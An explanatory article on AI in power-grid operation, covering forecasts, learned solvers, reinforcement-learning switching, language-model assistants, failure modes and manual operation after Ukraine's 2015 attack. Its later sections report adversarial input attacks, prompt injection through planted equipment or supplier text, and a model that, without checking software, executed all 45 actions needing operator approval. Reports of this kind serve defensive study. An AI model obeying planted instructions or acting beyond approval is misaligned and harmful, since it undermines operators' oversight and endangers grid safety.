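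The NCSC recommends taking systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them. A PLC can often keep running a pump without an internet connection, so this may cause little disruption. But at an unstaffed wind farm, going offline means sending a technician whenever something needs adjusting. Even without a patch, owners can at least replace factory passwords and limit who can connect from outside. Those two steps would have blocked many of the routes attackers used in Poland, whether or not the attackers had AI.

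## Where AI is used in running grids

Grid companies use AI mainly to predict supply and demand, and they are testing tools that recommend actions to operators. These tools are advisory, meaning that a person must approve each action. Closed-loop AI acts without approval, and no large transmission grid is publicly known to run under it. AGC and conventional dispatch already work with little human involvement, but they follow formulas that engineers wrote, while the AI systems described here learn from examples or trial and error.

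| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Weather, past demand, meter readings | Expected demand, generation or stored energy | Staff, unless the forecast goes straight into dispatch |
| Fast power-flow estimates | Network map, generation, demand | Estimated voltages and line flows | Engineers, who can recheck them with a conventional solver |
| Alarm sorting and written advice | Alarms, logs, operating procedures | A ranked list, summary or recommendation | The operator |
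| Proposed switching | The current state of the grid, forecasts | Lines to open or substations to rearrange | The operator |
| Closed-loop control | Local measurements, prices, signals from the grid | Commands to a battery, building or other device | Nobody approves each command, but the owner sets limits beforehand |

A forecast can affect the grid more directly than its place in the table suggests. If it feeds an automatic dispatch program, it changes the output of power stations without anyone approving the forecast first.

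### Forecasts

Texas's system operator, ERCOT, uses AI forecasts every day. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one tool that predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold and another that predicts the demand of large flexible customers, such as cryptocurrency mines. The battery forecast is useful because a battery's power rating doesn't show how long it can last. A 100 MW battery with 25 MWh left can run at full power for only 15 minutes.

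Both tools update every hour. They forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. Seven models each make a forecast, and the tool averages them. Most of these models use decision trees, which reach a number through a series of yes-or-no questions about the data. Averaging partly cancels out errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't help when every model makes the same mistake, which is more likely in weather unlike any in their training data. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a separate neural network of a type that retains information from earlier in a sequence.

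ERCOT was also developing a tool in August 2025 to find errors in the data that its dispatch program uses. These errors cause most of the odd prices in its market. Some went unnoticed for more than six months under the older system of fixed rules. ERCOT says early results show that the new tool finds causes faster.

Britain's grid operator, NESO, also uses solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that trains its AI models partly on satellite images of clouds. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google to move towards AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

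Forecasting suits AI because operators soon learn what demand or solar output was and can measure the error. They already hold reserve capacity for forecast errors, so a somewhat worse forecast usually costs money before it endangers the grid.

### A learned substitute for a power-flow solver

Control rooms and planners constantly calculate how power would flow if something changed. For each junction i in the network, the useful power entering the grid must satisfy

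Pᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ(Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

V is the size of the voltage at each junction, and θᵢⱼ is the difference in voltage angle between junctions i and j. G and B describe the network's electrical properties, and the sum covers junction i and every junction connected to it. A similar equation covers reactive power. Like a state estimator, a conventional solver starts with a guess and corrects it until the error is tiny.

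A learned model skips these repeated corrections. Its developers first run a conventional solver on many combinations of network layout, generation and demand. They then train a neural network to predict the voltages directly, by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce

Σ (predicted value − solver's value)²

across all the examples. Training can take a long time, but each prediction afterwards takes very little.

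Another way to train such a model is to hide some of the values in each example and have the model fill them in. This could help with state estimation where meters are missing. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes this use for local networks and other places with few measurements. A model trained on a broad range of conditions, which engineers can then adapt to several tasks, is called a foundation model.

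GridSearch, a project at the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory, uses a grid foundation model to screen thousands of places where a data centre or other large customer could connect. The model comes from an open-source project whose contributors include IBM Research, the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec and Argonne National Laboratory. R&D World reports that Hendrik Hamann, Brookhaven's chief AI scientist for this field, says it has run up to 1,000 times faster than conventional simulation and can do in minutes what used to take months. These figures come from the developer, and Hamann gave none for accuracy. Argonne claims a 4,000-fold gain, but this is also for speed.

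Speed matters when checking whether a grid can withstand two failures at once. A grid with 2,000 lines, transformers and generators has 2,000 possible single failures but almost 2 million possible pairs. At one second per pair, a conventional solver on one computer would need about 23 days to check them all. An AI model that was 1,000 times faster would need about 33 minutes. Rechecking the worst 1% of cases with the conventional solver would take another five and a half hours.

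This works only if the learned model puts the dangerous cases in that 1%. Suppose it predicts that a line would carry 97% of its limit when the true figure is 102%. If engineers recheck only predictions above 100%, they will miss the overload. They could recheck everything above 90% instead, though this takes more computing time. They can also put the predicted voltages back into the power-flow equations. If the voltages imply that 106 MW reaches a town that draws 100 MW, the prediction is wrong. This check takes little computing time because it evaluates the equations once instead of solving them.

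Hamann's comparison of months with minutes also needs care, because engineers studying a new connection have to collect data and agree who will pay for upgrades, and faster calculations don't shorten that work. The US Department of Energy has a more modest target of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster.

GridSearch is a planning tool, so if it made a mistake, planners would usually have time for another study before anyone built anything. Control room staff using a learned solver would have much less time. ERCOT lists control rooms as a possible use for one because its calculation of the cheapest safe operating point is so slow that staff have to limit how much they study in real time.

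### Reinforcement learning for switching

Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line by disconnecting a different one. Suppose three identical lines join A, B and C in a triangle. Power stations at A and B produce 200 MW and 100 MW, and customers at C use all 300 MW. Two-thirds of each station's power takes the direct line to C, and the rest flows over the other two lines.

| Line | Limit | Flow with all lines closed | Flow with A–B open |
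|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | 220 MW | 167 MW | 200 MW |
| B–C | 120 MW | 133 MW | 100 MW |
| A–B | 100 MW | 33 MW | None |

Opening A–B removes the overload without changing either station's output. But the station at A now depends on a single line, so the next failure could do more harm.

In a real grid, many substations have two busbars, the metal bars to which lines connect, and operators can choose which lines share a bar. Ten connections can be split between two bars in 512 ways, counting splits that differ only by swapping the bars as one. Two such substations together have 262,144 combinations. An arrangement that works now may cause an overload in three hours, when demand rises.

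In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a when the grid is in state s. After each attempt, the program updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state of the grid, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards.

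Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the program estimates the value of opening line A–B at 50 points. It opens the line and receives 10 points for removing the overload. If the best action from the new state is worth 60, the term in brackets is 10 + 54 − 50, or 14, and the estimate rises to 51.4. If opening the line instead causes a blackout, which ends the simulation and carries a penalty of 100 points, the estimate falls from 50 to 35. After many attempts, the program learns to choose actions that keep the grid safe for longer. A real grid has too many states to list, so a neural network estimates Q for states the program hasn't encountered.

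RTE, the French transmission system operator, has tested this approach since 2019 in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants train a program to operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The program receives data on line flows, demand, generation and equipment condition, and can open or close lines or rearrange a substation. In later editions it could also adjust generators. Lines disconnect if they stay overloaded, and the run ends if the grid blacks out. RTE made the task harder by adding an opponent that disconnected lines. One edition also tested whether a program could warn a human operator before it got into trouble.

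The successful programs often combined learning with ordinary engineering. Many did nothing while every line was well below its limit. When a line came close to overloading, they simulated each action on a shortlist of useful ones before choosing. This would suit a control room, because an operator could check the simulated result before approving the switch. But a competition score measures performance only on simulated days, and on a real grid a breaker may fail to move or a reading may be wrong. There appears to be no public evidence that RTE lets a program from these competitions switch its live grid.

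China's State Grid, which runs most of the country's network, has gone further with voltage control. Its engineers reported in 2020 that they had installed a reinforcement learning program in a control centre in Jiangsu province, where it exchanged data with the EMS every five minutes. In tests on snapshots of the real grid, it produced recommendations for voltage and losses in under a second. These tests do not show that the program controlled equipment without human supervision. State Grid has since announced its own large AI model, but the announcement is weak evidence of what its control rooms do.

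The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has a research project, HADREC, that applies reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. A fast program could help most in an emergency, but that is also when people have the least time to check what it proposes.

### Language models that call engineering software

A language model can explain an alarm or summarise a procedure, but it calculates power flows poorly because it predicts likely text, and nothing in that process makes the numbers obey the equations above. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that a system report a number only if trusted engineering software calculated it and the result passed a separate check.

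Suppose an operator asks whether a line can go out of service at noon. A language model turns the question into a structured request that names the line, the time and the forecast to use. A power-flow solver removes the line from its model of the grid and calculates the new flows. A verification program checks whether the solver reached an answer and whether all voltages and flows are within limits. The language model writes an explanation of the result. If the check fails, the system can correct the request and try again a limited number of times, or report that it has no valid answer.

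The solver's output is z = T(h), where T is the chosen tool and h is the request with its context. The language model's answer is y = H(x, c, z), where x is the operator's question and c is other material, such as the relevant procedure. The numbers in the answer should come only from the solver's output.

Rojas and colleagues compared this design with a language model working alone in a test of scheduling electric car charging. The model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much requested energy undelivered as the version that called an optimiser. That version matched the optimiser's best schedule, as expected. The language model made the software easier to use but did not improve the schedules.

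The results on grid failures were weaker. Another of their agents tried to fix 39 simulated cases in which a failure pushed the grid outside its limits. It fixed 17 of them (44%) and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%. An operator might find that useful as a first suggestion. The verification program can also miss errors in how the language model reads the question. If the model misreads it and removes the wrong line, the solver can still return a valid answer about that line.

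eGridGPT, from the laboratory formerly known as NREL and now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is an early design of this kind for control rooms. Choi and colleagues describe a language model linked to other programs, including a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid), and a display that changes to suit the operator's question. An operator could ask about a group of alarms, see the relevant part of the network and compare possible responses before doing anything.

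By June 2026 the project included SEA-IT, an alarm dashboard funded by the Department of Energy that runs an AI model on local computers. There appears to be no published accuracy figure for it. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) gives several reasons why such tools are hard to bring into real control rooms. Confidentiality agreements cover much of the data that developers would need for training. Utilities keep control systems off the cloud to comply with NERC's security rules, and they must justify to regulators the cost of upgrading their own hardware. An extreme event may also be unlike anything in a model's training data.

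ERCOT says it might use similar assistants to search its manuals, interpret large amounts of SCADA data or recommend load shedding in an emergency. Searching a manual and recommending a power cut may use the same language model, but the consequences of an error are very different. An operator can check a quotation by opening the manual, but checking a load-shedding recommendation requires a new calculation during the emergency.

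### AI that acts without approval

Closed-loop AI is easiest to find at the edge of the grid, where owners control their own equipment. Tesla's Autobidder software, for example, forecasts prices and decides when large batteries should charge, discharge or offer services to the grid. It operates within limits the owner sets, without a person approving each command.

Buildings can respond in a similar way, because they stay warm for a while when the heating slows down. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a model of one very cold week in Europe. In the model, AI that automatically adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but had little effect on prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.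 The benefit may be smaller in an ordinary week.

Data centres can also reduce their own demand. In December 2025 the start-up Emerald AI led a British trial with National Grid and Nvidia, using software that decides which computing jobs can wait. During simulated grid emergencies, the software cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute while protecting the most critical work. The figures come from National Grid's venture capital arm, National Grid Partners, which has invested in Emerald AI. A response that fast could replace some reserve, but it would be too slow to stop the first fall in frequency after a large power station fails, because load shedding can begin within a few seconds.

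Many of these systems are small compared with a transmission grid, and one that heats a building badly mainly affects the building's owner. But if thousands of systems respond to the same price or signal, they can change demand by as much as a power station's output.

Distribution companies have more reason to automate than transmission companies because their networks have too many small devices for staff to adjust by hand. RAND says grid operators have begun to use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults. But much of the automatic switching on local networks follows fixed rules, and companies may call a system "smart" whether or not it uses AI.

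### What is in use and what is planned

| Organisation | Use | Status in the latest public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Forecasts of stored energy and large flexible demand | Deployed |
| NESO | Solar forecasts | Deployed |
| ERCOT | Finding errors in dispatch data | In development |
| State Grid | Voltage control | Trial in a provincial control centre |
| RTE | Switching by reinforcement learning | Competitions on simulated grids |
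| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Alarm dashboard | Demonstration |
| Brookhaven | Screening new connections | In development |
| PNNL and Amazon Web Services | Advice during emergencies | Planned tests in a laboratory control centre |

PJM has also experimented with AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that AI had great potential but would take time to realise it, and set out five needs that an operator must meet to deploy AI and keep it running. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied AI in grid operation from 2022 to 2024, partly because AI might reduce the amount of data that operators must deal with.

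The newest American projects belong to the Genesis Mission, a government programme that aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) reported that the programme was funding AI to help manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time, though the funding doesn't show that control rooms are using these tools.

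PNNL's partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, supports the same programme. PNNL researchers will test AI in the laboratory's operating centre, on scenarios that may include a hurricane, a cyberattack or the choice of which lines to switch off during a wildfire. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI. PNNL's Todd Hay, quoted by AZoM, says that people cannot keep up with data centres and need automated tools to help them make informed decisions. Because a data centre's demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, the tools would have to warn operators beforehand or help them deal with the aftermath.

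The surveys suggest wide interest in AI but provide less evidence about its use in control rooms. National Grid Partners surveyed 134 innovation leaders at American utilities between May and July 2026 and found that 78% were deploying or putting into operation at least one AI application to manage requests for new connections, which is mainly planning work. National Grid Partners invests in companies that sell AI to utilities, and innovation leaders may be more enthusiastic about AI than the people who run the grid. Going from a pilot to full use took more than a year at 84% of the organisations, up from 66% in 2024, so many tools now in testing may not reach daily use until late 2027 or later.

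ERCOT's list of obstacles helps to explain the delay. Much of its data is incomplete or scattered across systems, and few staff know how to develop AI models. ERCOT also warns that data may need stronger protection once an AI system uses it for critical decisions. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". An operator who followed bad advice might then be unable to show investigators where it came from.

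### NERC's position

NERC published a white paper in 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper is guidance, so it neither authorises nor forbids companies to hand control to AI. NERC's binding standards still make grid companies responsible for keeping the grid within its limits, whatever software they use, and require the staff who run the high-voltage grid in real time to hold a NERC certificate. AI systems have no equivalent certificate, which Choi lists among the obstacles to using them in a control room.

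NERC appears to have taken no later position on AI as a control-room tool. A NERC working group published a guideline in May 2026, but it concerns data centres and other large customers. In its *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, describes that guidance as voluntary too.

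## How AI in grid operation can fail

An AI tool can give a wrong answer while every meter, computer and communication link around it works normally. Conditions on the grid may be unlike anything in its training data, its answer may be physically impossible, or someone may have tampered with its inputs. Many similar tools may also respond to the same signal at once, and an operator may act on bad advice without noticing that it is wrong. Few AI tools act on real grids, so most of the evidence about these failures comes from simulations of small grids.

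### Conditions missing from the training data

A neural network learns patterns from examples and may keep applying them when they no longer hold. For example, if two parallel lines share a flow of 600 MW, a model trained only on days when both were in service may learn that each carries half. If one line fails, the model may still predict 300 MW on the other, which now carries all 600. A storm colder than any on record, or a new data centre that changes the pattern of demand, can cause forecast errors in the same way.

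In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in learned power-flow solvers, neural networks that predict voltages directly instead of calculating them step by step. They trained eight networks on a standard test grid with 14 junctions. They then varied the level and pattern of demand and changed which lines connected the junctions, producing 50 layouts in all. They counted an answer as usable if its voltages were within limits and the power flows they implied were close enough to the true ones.

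| Test | Usable answers, lowest to highest of the eight networks |
|---|---|
| Trained on one layout, tested on all 50 | 9.6–21.8% |
| Trained and tested on all 50 layouts | 5.7–19.3% |
| Trained on one layout, tested on the 20 most altered ones with different demand | 0% |

An answer counted as "close enough" if the typical power imbalance at a junction was no more than twice the typical demand there. In the hardest test, every answer failed even this lenient standard.

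The neural networks also did badly on layouts they had trained on, so unfamiliar conditions can't fully explain the poor results. The neural networks were small, and larger ones might do better. Five of the eight received only the demand at each junction, so their input didn't show when a line was open. But the three that also received a map of the grid did no better in the first test.

Other results are more encouraging. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) reports a learned solver whose average voltage error on the same 14-junction grid rose only from 0.033% to 0.072% of normal voltage when random pairs of lines were out of service. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) tested another solver on 100 single-line failures in a 118-junction grid, and on demand at 120 to 150% of normal. Under heavy demand its error rose, but it remained stable. Its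 training examples had included demand of up to 200% of normal, so this test stayed within the range it was trained on. On a different test grid, at least one of its predictions was catastrophically wrong.

A fairer test would focus on rare, difficult cases. *PFΔ* (2025), a public set of test problems, includes grids under so much stress that the power-flow equations are close to having no solution.

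### Answers that break physical laws

Small errors in a model's predicted voltage angles can produce large errors in power flow, because a line's flow depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends. Suppose those angles are 20 and 18 degrees and the line carries 100 MW, or 50 MW per degree. A model that predicts 20.5 and 17.5 degrees is less than 3% off at each end, but its prediction implies a flow of 150 MW. Errors in the opposite direction would make the flow look too low, which could hide an overload.

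Liu and colleagues found many cases in which a neural network predicted voltages accurately but the power flows implied by those voltages were not usable. The *PowerModelsGAT-AI* result is also limited as evidence, because a small average voltage error doesn't guarantee that power balances at every junction.

Developers can train a network to respect physics by adding a penalty to the error it tries to reduce:

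total error = prediction error + W × physics error

The physics error measures how far an answer departs from the grid's equations, and W sets how much that error counts. Two of the eight networks used this method. One had the best score in the first test, at 21.8%, but an ordinary network reached 20.6%. Both physics-trained networks scored zero in the hardest test. The penalty discourages violations during training, but it doesn't stop the finished network from giving an impossible answer.

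### Altered measurements and planted instructions

An attacker can mislead an AI tool by altering its inputs, without breaking into the tool itself. False data injection misleads a state estimator in a similar way, but an attacker targeting an AI tool can choose changes that push it towards a particular decision.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested this on a reinforcement learning program that relieved overloads on the 14-junction grid. The program chose an action every five minutes for up to 28 simulated days. They altered only the readings the program received, not the simulated grid itself.

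| Interference | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Performance compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random missing or wrong readings | 6–34, depending on how often errors occurred | Reward and survival time mostly above 90% |
| Changes of up to 10%, calculated at every step to make the best action look worse | 2 | Reward and survival time above 90% |
| Changes chosen by a second learning program | 53 | Reward, survival time and reward per action all below 30% |

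A survival time below 30% means that a grid that would normally have lasted 1,000 steps failed, on average, before step 300. The program survived random errors but took more actions to earn the same reward. On a real grid, every extra switching operation wears equipment and creates another chance of a mistake.

The second learning program did so much damage partly because it learned when to interfere. It practised against the switching program in simulation, so a real attacker would probably need a copy of the switching program or a good imitation. It could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a control room's ordinary data checks might catch. The result shows a serious weakness in the switching program, but a real attacker might do less damage.

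Language models are also vulnerable because they receive both instructions and data as text. A model may treat a sentence planted in an equipment description or a supplier's notice as an instruction.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI operators respond to hostile messages in a simulated control room for a nuclear power plant, not a grid. Five AI agents with different roles ran the plant while an attacker sent up to ten messages per session, posing, for example, as a manager or a supplier. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of its critical safety functions, so the result did not depend on how anyone interpreted the agents' replies.

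Each of the four language models that Lee and colleagues tested failed against some attacks, but rarely the same ones. Extra safeguards made some models safer and others less safe, so a utility that replaces its model would have to test its safeguards again. Lee and colleagues replayed recorded attacks to compare the models fairly, and an attacker who adapted to each model might do better. Their results can't be converted into a failure rate for a grid assistant, which would have different tools, procedures and permissions.

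### Many systems with the same response

AGC gives each area its own share of an imbalance to correct, because otherwise every area would respond to the same shortage. AI systems that control batteries, buildings or data centres may have no such arrangement.

Suppose a grid is 300 MW short and ten battery fleets run the same software. Each fleet detects the shortage and supplies a third of it, or 100 MW. Together they supply 1,000 MW and turn the shortage into a surplus of 700 MW. If each fleet then corrects a third of the surplus, the grid ends up about 1,630 MW short. In symbols,

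e′ = (1 − N × k) × e

Here e is the imbalance before the fleets respond, e′ is the imbalance afterwards, N is the number of fleets and k is the share that each one corrects. The imbalance shrinks only if N × k is between 0 and 2. Ten fleets that each correct 5% would halve it at every step. A developer who tested one fleet alone with k at one third would see the imbalance shrink, and might never discover that it would not shrink with six or more such fleets.

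There appears to be no published experiment showing this effect with AI controllers on a real grid, and no known outage caused by it. The closest documented cases involve ordinary software. Wind farms in South Australia, and data centres in Virginia in a separate event, reacted almost simultaneously because many of them counted voltage dips in a similar way.

Using different AI models would help against a hostile message that fools only one of them. It would help less when the models respond to prices, since models from ten companies may all decide to charge batteries when power is cheap. Random delays and limits on how fast each fleet can change its output would spread the response over time, but they would also make the fleets less useful when the grid needs power immediately.

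### People who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it enough. It matters because most plans for AI in control rooms rely on an operator to catch mistakes. In the Idaho National Laboratory's guide *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) tell utilities to treat AI as an assistant to human judgement and to sort possible uses by how much harm a failure could do.

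There appears to be no published controlled study of automation bias among grid operators. The closest control-room research concerns workload. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) cites a study of energy control rooms to support the point that operators carry a measurable mental load when they work across several screens under time pressure. A heavy workload probably makes careful checking harder, but research on workload doesn't show how often operators would accept bad advice from an AI.

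Past accidents offer some evidence about conventional software. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators believed their screens over the people who phoned them. In Wyoming in 2025, operators already distrusted their contingency analysis but could not tell which result was wrong, and they still acted on a wrong one.

A more accurate tool may make errors harder to notice. Mylonas and his co-authors built an AI assistant for control rooms that chose the wrong data or settings in about 3.5% of ordinary tasks. An operator who asked it 30 questions in a shift would get about one answer with such an error, and the other 29 would give no reason to doubt the tool.

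The team now plans to run the missing experiment, in which the same people will work in a simulated control room with and without the assistant. The researchers will measure participants' speed and errors, whether their trust matches the assistant's reliability, and whether they notice when an answer comes from the wrong data.

### Checking each proposal before it takes effect

The main safeguard is to put conventional software between the AI and anything it can affect. A detailed example is the assistant that Mylonas and colleagues presented in September 2026, which answers questions about a simplified model of the Greek transmission grid with 35 junctions and 46 lines.

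The language model can only choose from nine approved tools and fill in details such as a date or the name of a line. One tool retrieves past measurements, and another simulates the loss of a line. None can operate equipment on the real grid. Separate software checks each request and enforces four rules:

- Only approved tools can run.
- The assistant must stop after a set number of steps, normally five.
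- Tools that do more than read or display data, including the line-loss simulation, need an operator's approval.
- Every number in the results shown to the operator must come from a tool or from the checked request, and the software inserts it.

The researchers tested four language models on 118 tasks, three times each. The error rates below cover the 62 tasks that were requests for ordinary information or analysis.

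| Language model | Wrong tool or details | Task not completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| Command-R 35B | 5.4% | 11.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 6.5% | 12.9% |

All four rules held in all 1,416 runs. The ranking is weak evidence of the models' general ability, because the team had developed its instructions with Mistral-Nemo. All four models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The strongest models of 2026 might make fewer mistakes, but many utilities keep control systems off the cloud, so small local models are a realistic choice.

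The researchers then ran the same model, Mistral-Nemo, without the checking software. It carried out all 45 requests that should have waited for approval, and only 39.2% of its answers were fully supported by the data, compared with 100% before. This test removed several protections at once. When the researchers removed only the two steps that summarise results and check the numbers in answers, unsupported figures reached the operator in 9 of 132 runs, or about 7%.

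The checks also worked against hostile inputs. In a longer series of 590 runs, Mistral-Nemo generated 15 requests for a tool outside the approved list, and the software blocked all of them. The attackers in these tests could influence the questions, the measurements and the availability of services, but the researchers assumed nobody could tamper with the checking software.

### What the checks miss

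In the longer series, 11 answers passed every check although they came from the wrong data or settings. Five used a similar but incorrect source, such as a solar forecast in place of a wind forecast. Three used the wrong hour, two started on the wrong day and one returned the wrong number of alerts. The software did not block these answers because the figures were genuine. Each answer named its source and time, so the operator had a chance to notice the error.

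Three other mistakes could have mattered more. The researchers asked for a simulation of losing two lines, and the model proposed losing only one. The software correctly held the proposal for approval. But an automated script played the operator, so the tests don't show whether a busy person would have noticed that the proposal left out the second line.

A check is also only as reliable as its model of the grid. The Greek model divides national demand equally among 20 points, so it could assign a large city the same demand as a rural district. Mylonas and his co-authors rely on earlier work for the model's accuracy, and their own tests cover the assistant's behaviour. A solver can correctly calculate a flow from such a model and still be wrong about the real line. Wrong parameters misled the Wyoming operators in this way, although no AI was involved.

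*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists further errors that can go undetected even when the solver works. The AI may write code for a different problem from the one the engineer meant, mix up units or leave out a limit. A power-flow calculation also describes only a steady state. It can't show whether the grid would settle after a disturbance, so a plan could satisfy every voltage and flow limit and still lead to growing oscillations. Checking for that requires a dynamic simulation with accurate models of generators and inverters.

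A series of commands can also cause problems when each one is acceptable by itself. Suppose an AI reduces the load on a line by discharging a 100 MW battery that holds 200 MWh, sending a valid command every five minutes from 4 pm. By 6 pm, after 24 commands, the battery is empty, just as evening demand peaks and too late to start another plant. All 24 commands would pass a check that tests each command separately. Human operators can make the same kind of mistake. In Spain in 2025, the steps they took to stop the oscillations also raised the voltage.

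The checking software can catch this only by simulating the whole plan over the coming hours, including the next likely failure. That works when the AI submits its plan in advance, but it is harder when the AI decides each step after seeing the result of the last one. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that errors build up over such repeated steps and spread between AI agents that work together. If each step had a 96.5% chance of being right and mistakes were independent, all ten steps of a ten-step plan would be right only 70% of the time.

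### What checking costs in time

The Greek assistant's software took 12 to 16 milliseconds to enforce the rules, but the language model was much slower. With one user, an answer took about 2.1 seconds on average, including 1.9 seconds for the language model and 0.16 for the retrieval or simulation. With eight users on one graphics processor, half the answers took longer than 6.9 seconds.

These delays are acceptable for an assistant that answers questions, but too long for the first response to a large generation loss. The measurements cover only requests that needed no approval, so they exclude the time a person would spend reading and deciding. Each simulation would also take longer on a larger grid.

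The time a learned solver saves depends on how many of its answers fail. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting any answer that breaks the grid's equations or limits and recalculating that case with a conventional solver. Suppose the conventional solver takes one second per case and the learned one takes a thousandth of a second. If every answer passes, 1,000 cases take one second, plus a little time for the checks. If 80% fail, the 1,000 cases take 801 seconds, only a fifth less than without AI. If all fail, as in the hardest test, the learned solver saves no time. Control rooms should therefore plan for the conventional solver's speed, since the learned one is most likely to fail when the grid is in an unusual state.

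### Reconstructing what an AI read and did

After a bad decision, investigators need to know what information the AI had, which tools it used and who approved the result. Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are one obstacle to wider use of AI in the industry.

An investigator who asks the AI the same question again may not get the same answer. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configuration and policies as well as on a model that may answer differently each time. The Greek team set its models to avoid random choices but still repeated every task, because some variation can remain. After a month, the system may also be using newer measurements, an updated model or different instructions.

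The record therefore has to exist before anything goes wrong. The Greek assistant stores each tool request with its details, result, duration and any approval. In all 590 runs of the longer series, these records matched the actions listed in the assistant's response. The records were enough for the researchers to trace all 11 wrong readings to a particular source, date, hour or count.

Such a log shows what the assistant did, but not why the language model chose the solar forecast. The model could generate an explanation afterwards, but it might be only a plausible story. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish such stories from testable explanations. For example, an investigator could change one word in the original question and see whether the model then chose the wind forecast.

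Meng and colleagues say that power-system researchers who use AI in a study should keep the original documents, the network layout and assumptions, the exact code and solver settings, failed runs, and the name of whoever approved each step. Much of this list would also suit a control room, though a utility would also need to keep the version of the language model and its instructions. Al-Refai and colleagues add that logs should be tamper-evident, so that any later change would show.

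## Running a grid without its computers

Grid companies can do much of their computers' work by hand, but more slowly and with far more staff. Three Ukrainian distribution companies had to do this after a cyberattack in December 2015. Their experience is the best evidence of how well manual operation works and how long it can last.

### Ukraine after December 2015

At more than 50 substations, crews switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers that the attackers had opened. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, the attack disconnected 30 substations and 80,000 customers from about 3:30 pm. All of them had power again by 6:56 pm, according to the SANS Institute's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*.

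The crews could work this way because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, as E&E News reports. IEEE Spectrum's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* also credits the grid's fairly shallow digital automation. The companies had automated enough for an attacker to open breakers remotely, but they had kept the switches that let a person close them again. The day also happened to be unusually mild, and many customers were used to power cuts, according to Sobczak and Behr (2016) in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*.

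Repairing the damaged control systems took much longer. More than two months later, staff still couldn't operate the breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that automation was missing for almost a year. Sobczak and Behr add that the companies hit hardest spent months in manual mode partly because they no longer trusted their own networks.

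Customers had electricity throughout those months, but the next fault would have been harder to deal with. A dispatcher without SCADA might learn about a failed line only when a customer phoned, and would then have to send someone to reroute the power.

### Keeping the old switches

In 2015, Michael Assante of the SANS Institute and two colleagues argued for putting people and non-programmable backup controls back on the most vital parts of the American grid, and the attack strengthened their case. One of the three remembered a worker called Fred, who slept at his substation with his dog and changed settings when asked. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, said the industry could still run manually because it had done so in the past.

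Marty Edwards, who led the US government's industrial cyber response team, was more cautious, telling E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread across several states. The SANS Institute warned that more automated utilities might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable thought that pursuing manual operation at the expense of better software security would be a step backward.

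A utility can keep its manual switches and improve its software, so Thomas's objection applies only if spending on one reduces spending on the other. Edwards's point is harder to answer, because someone has to reach a manual switch before it can be used.

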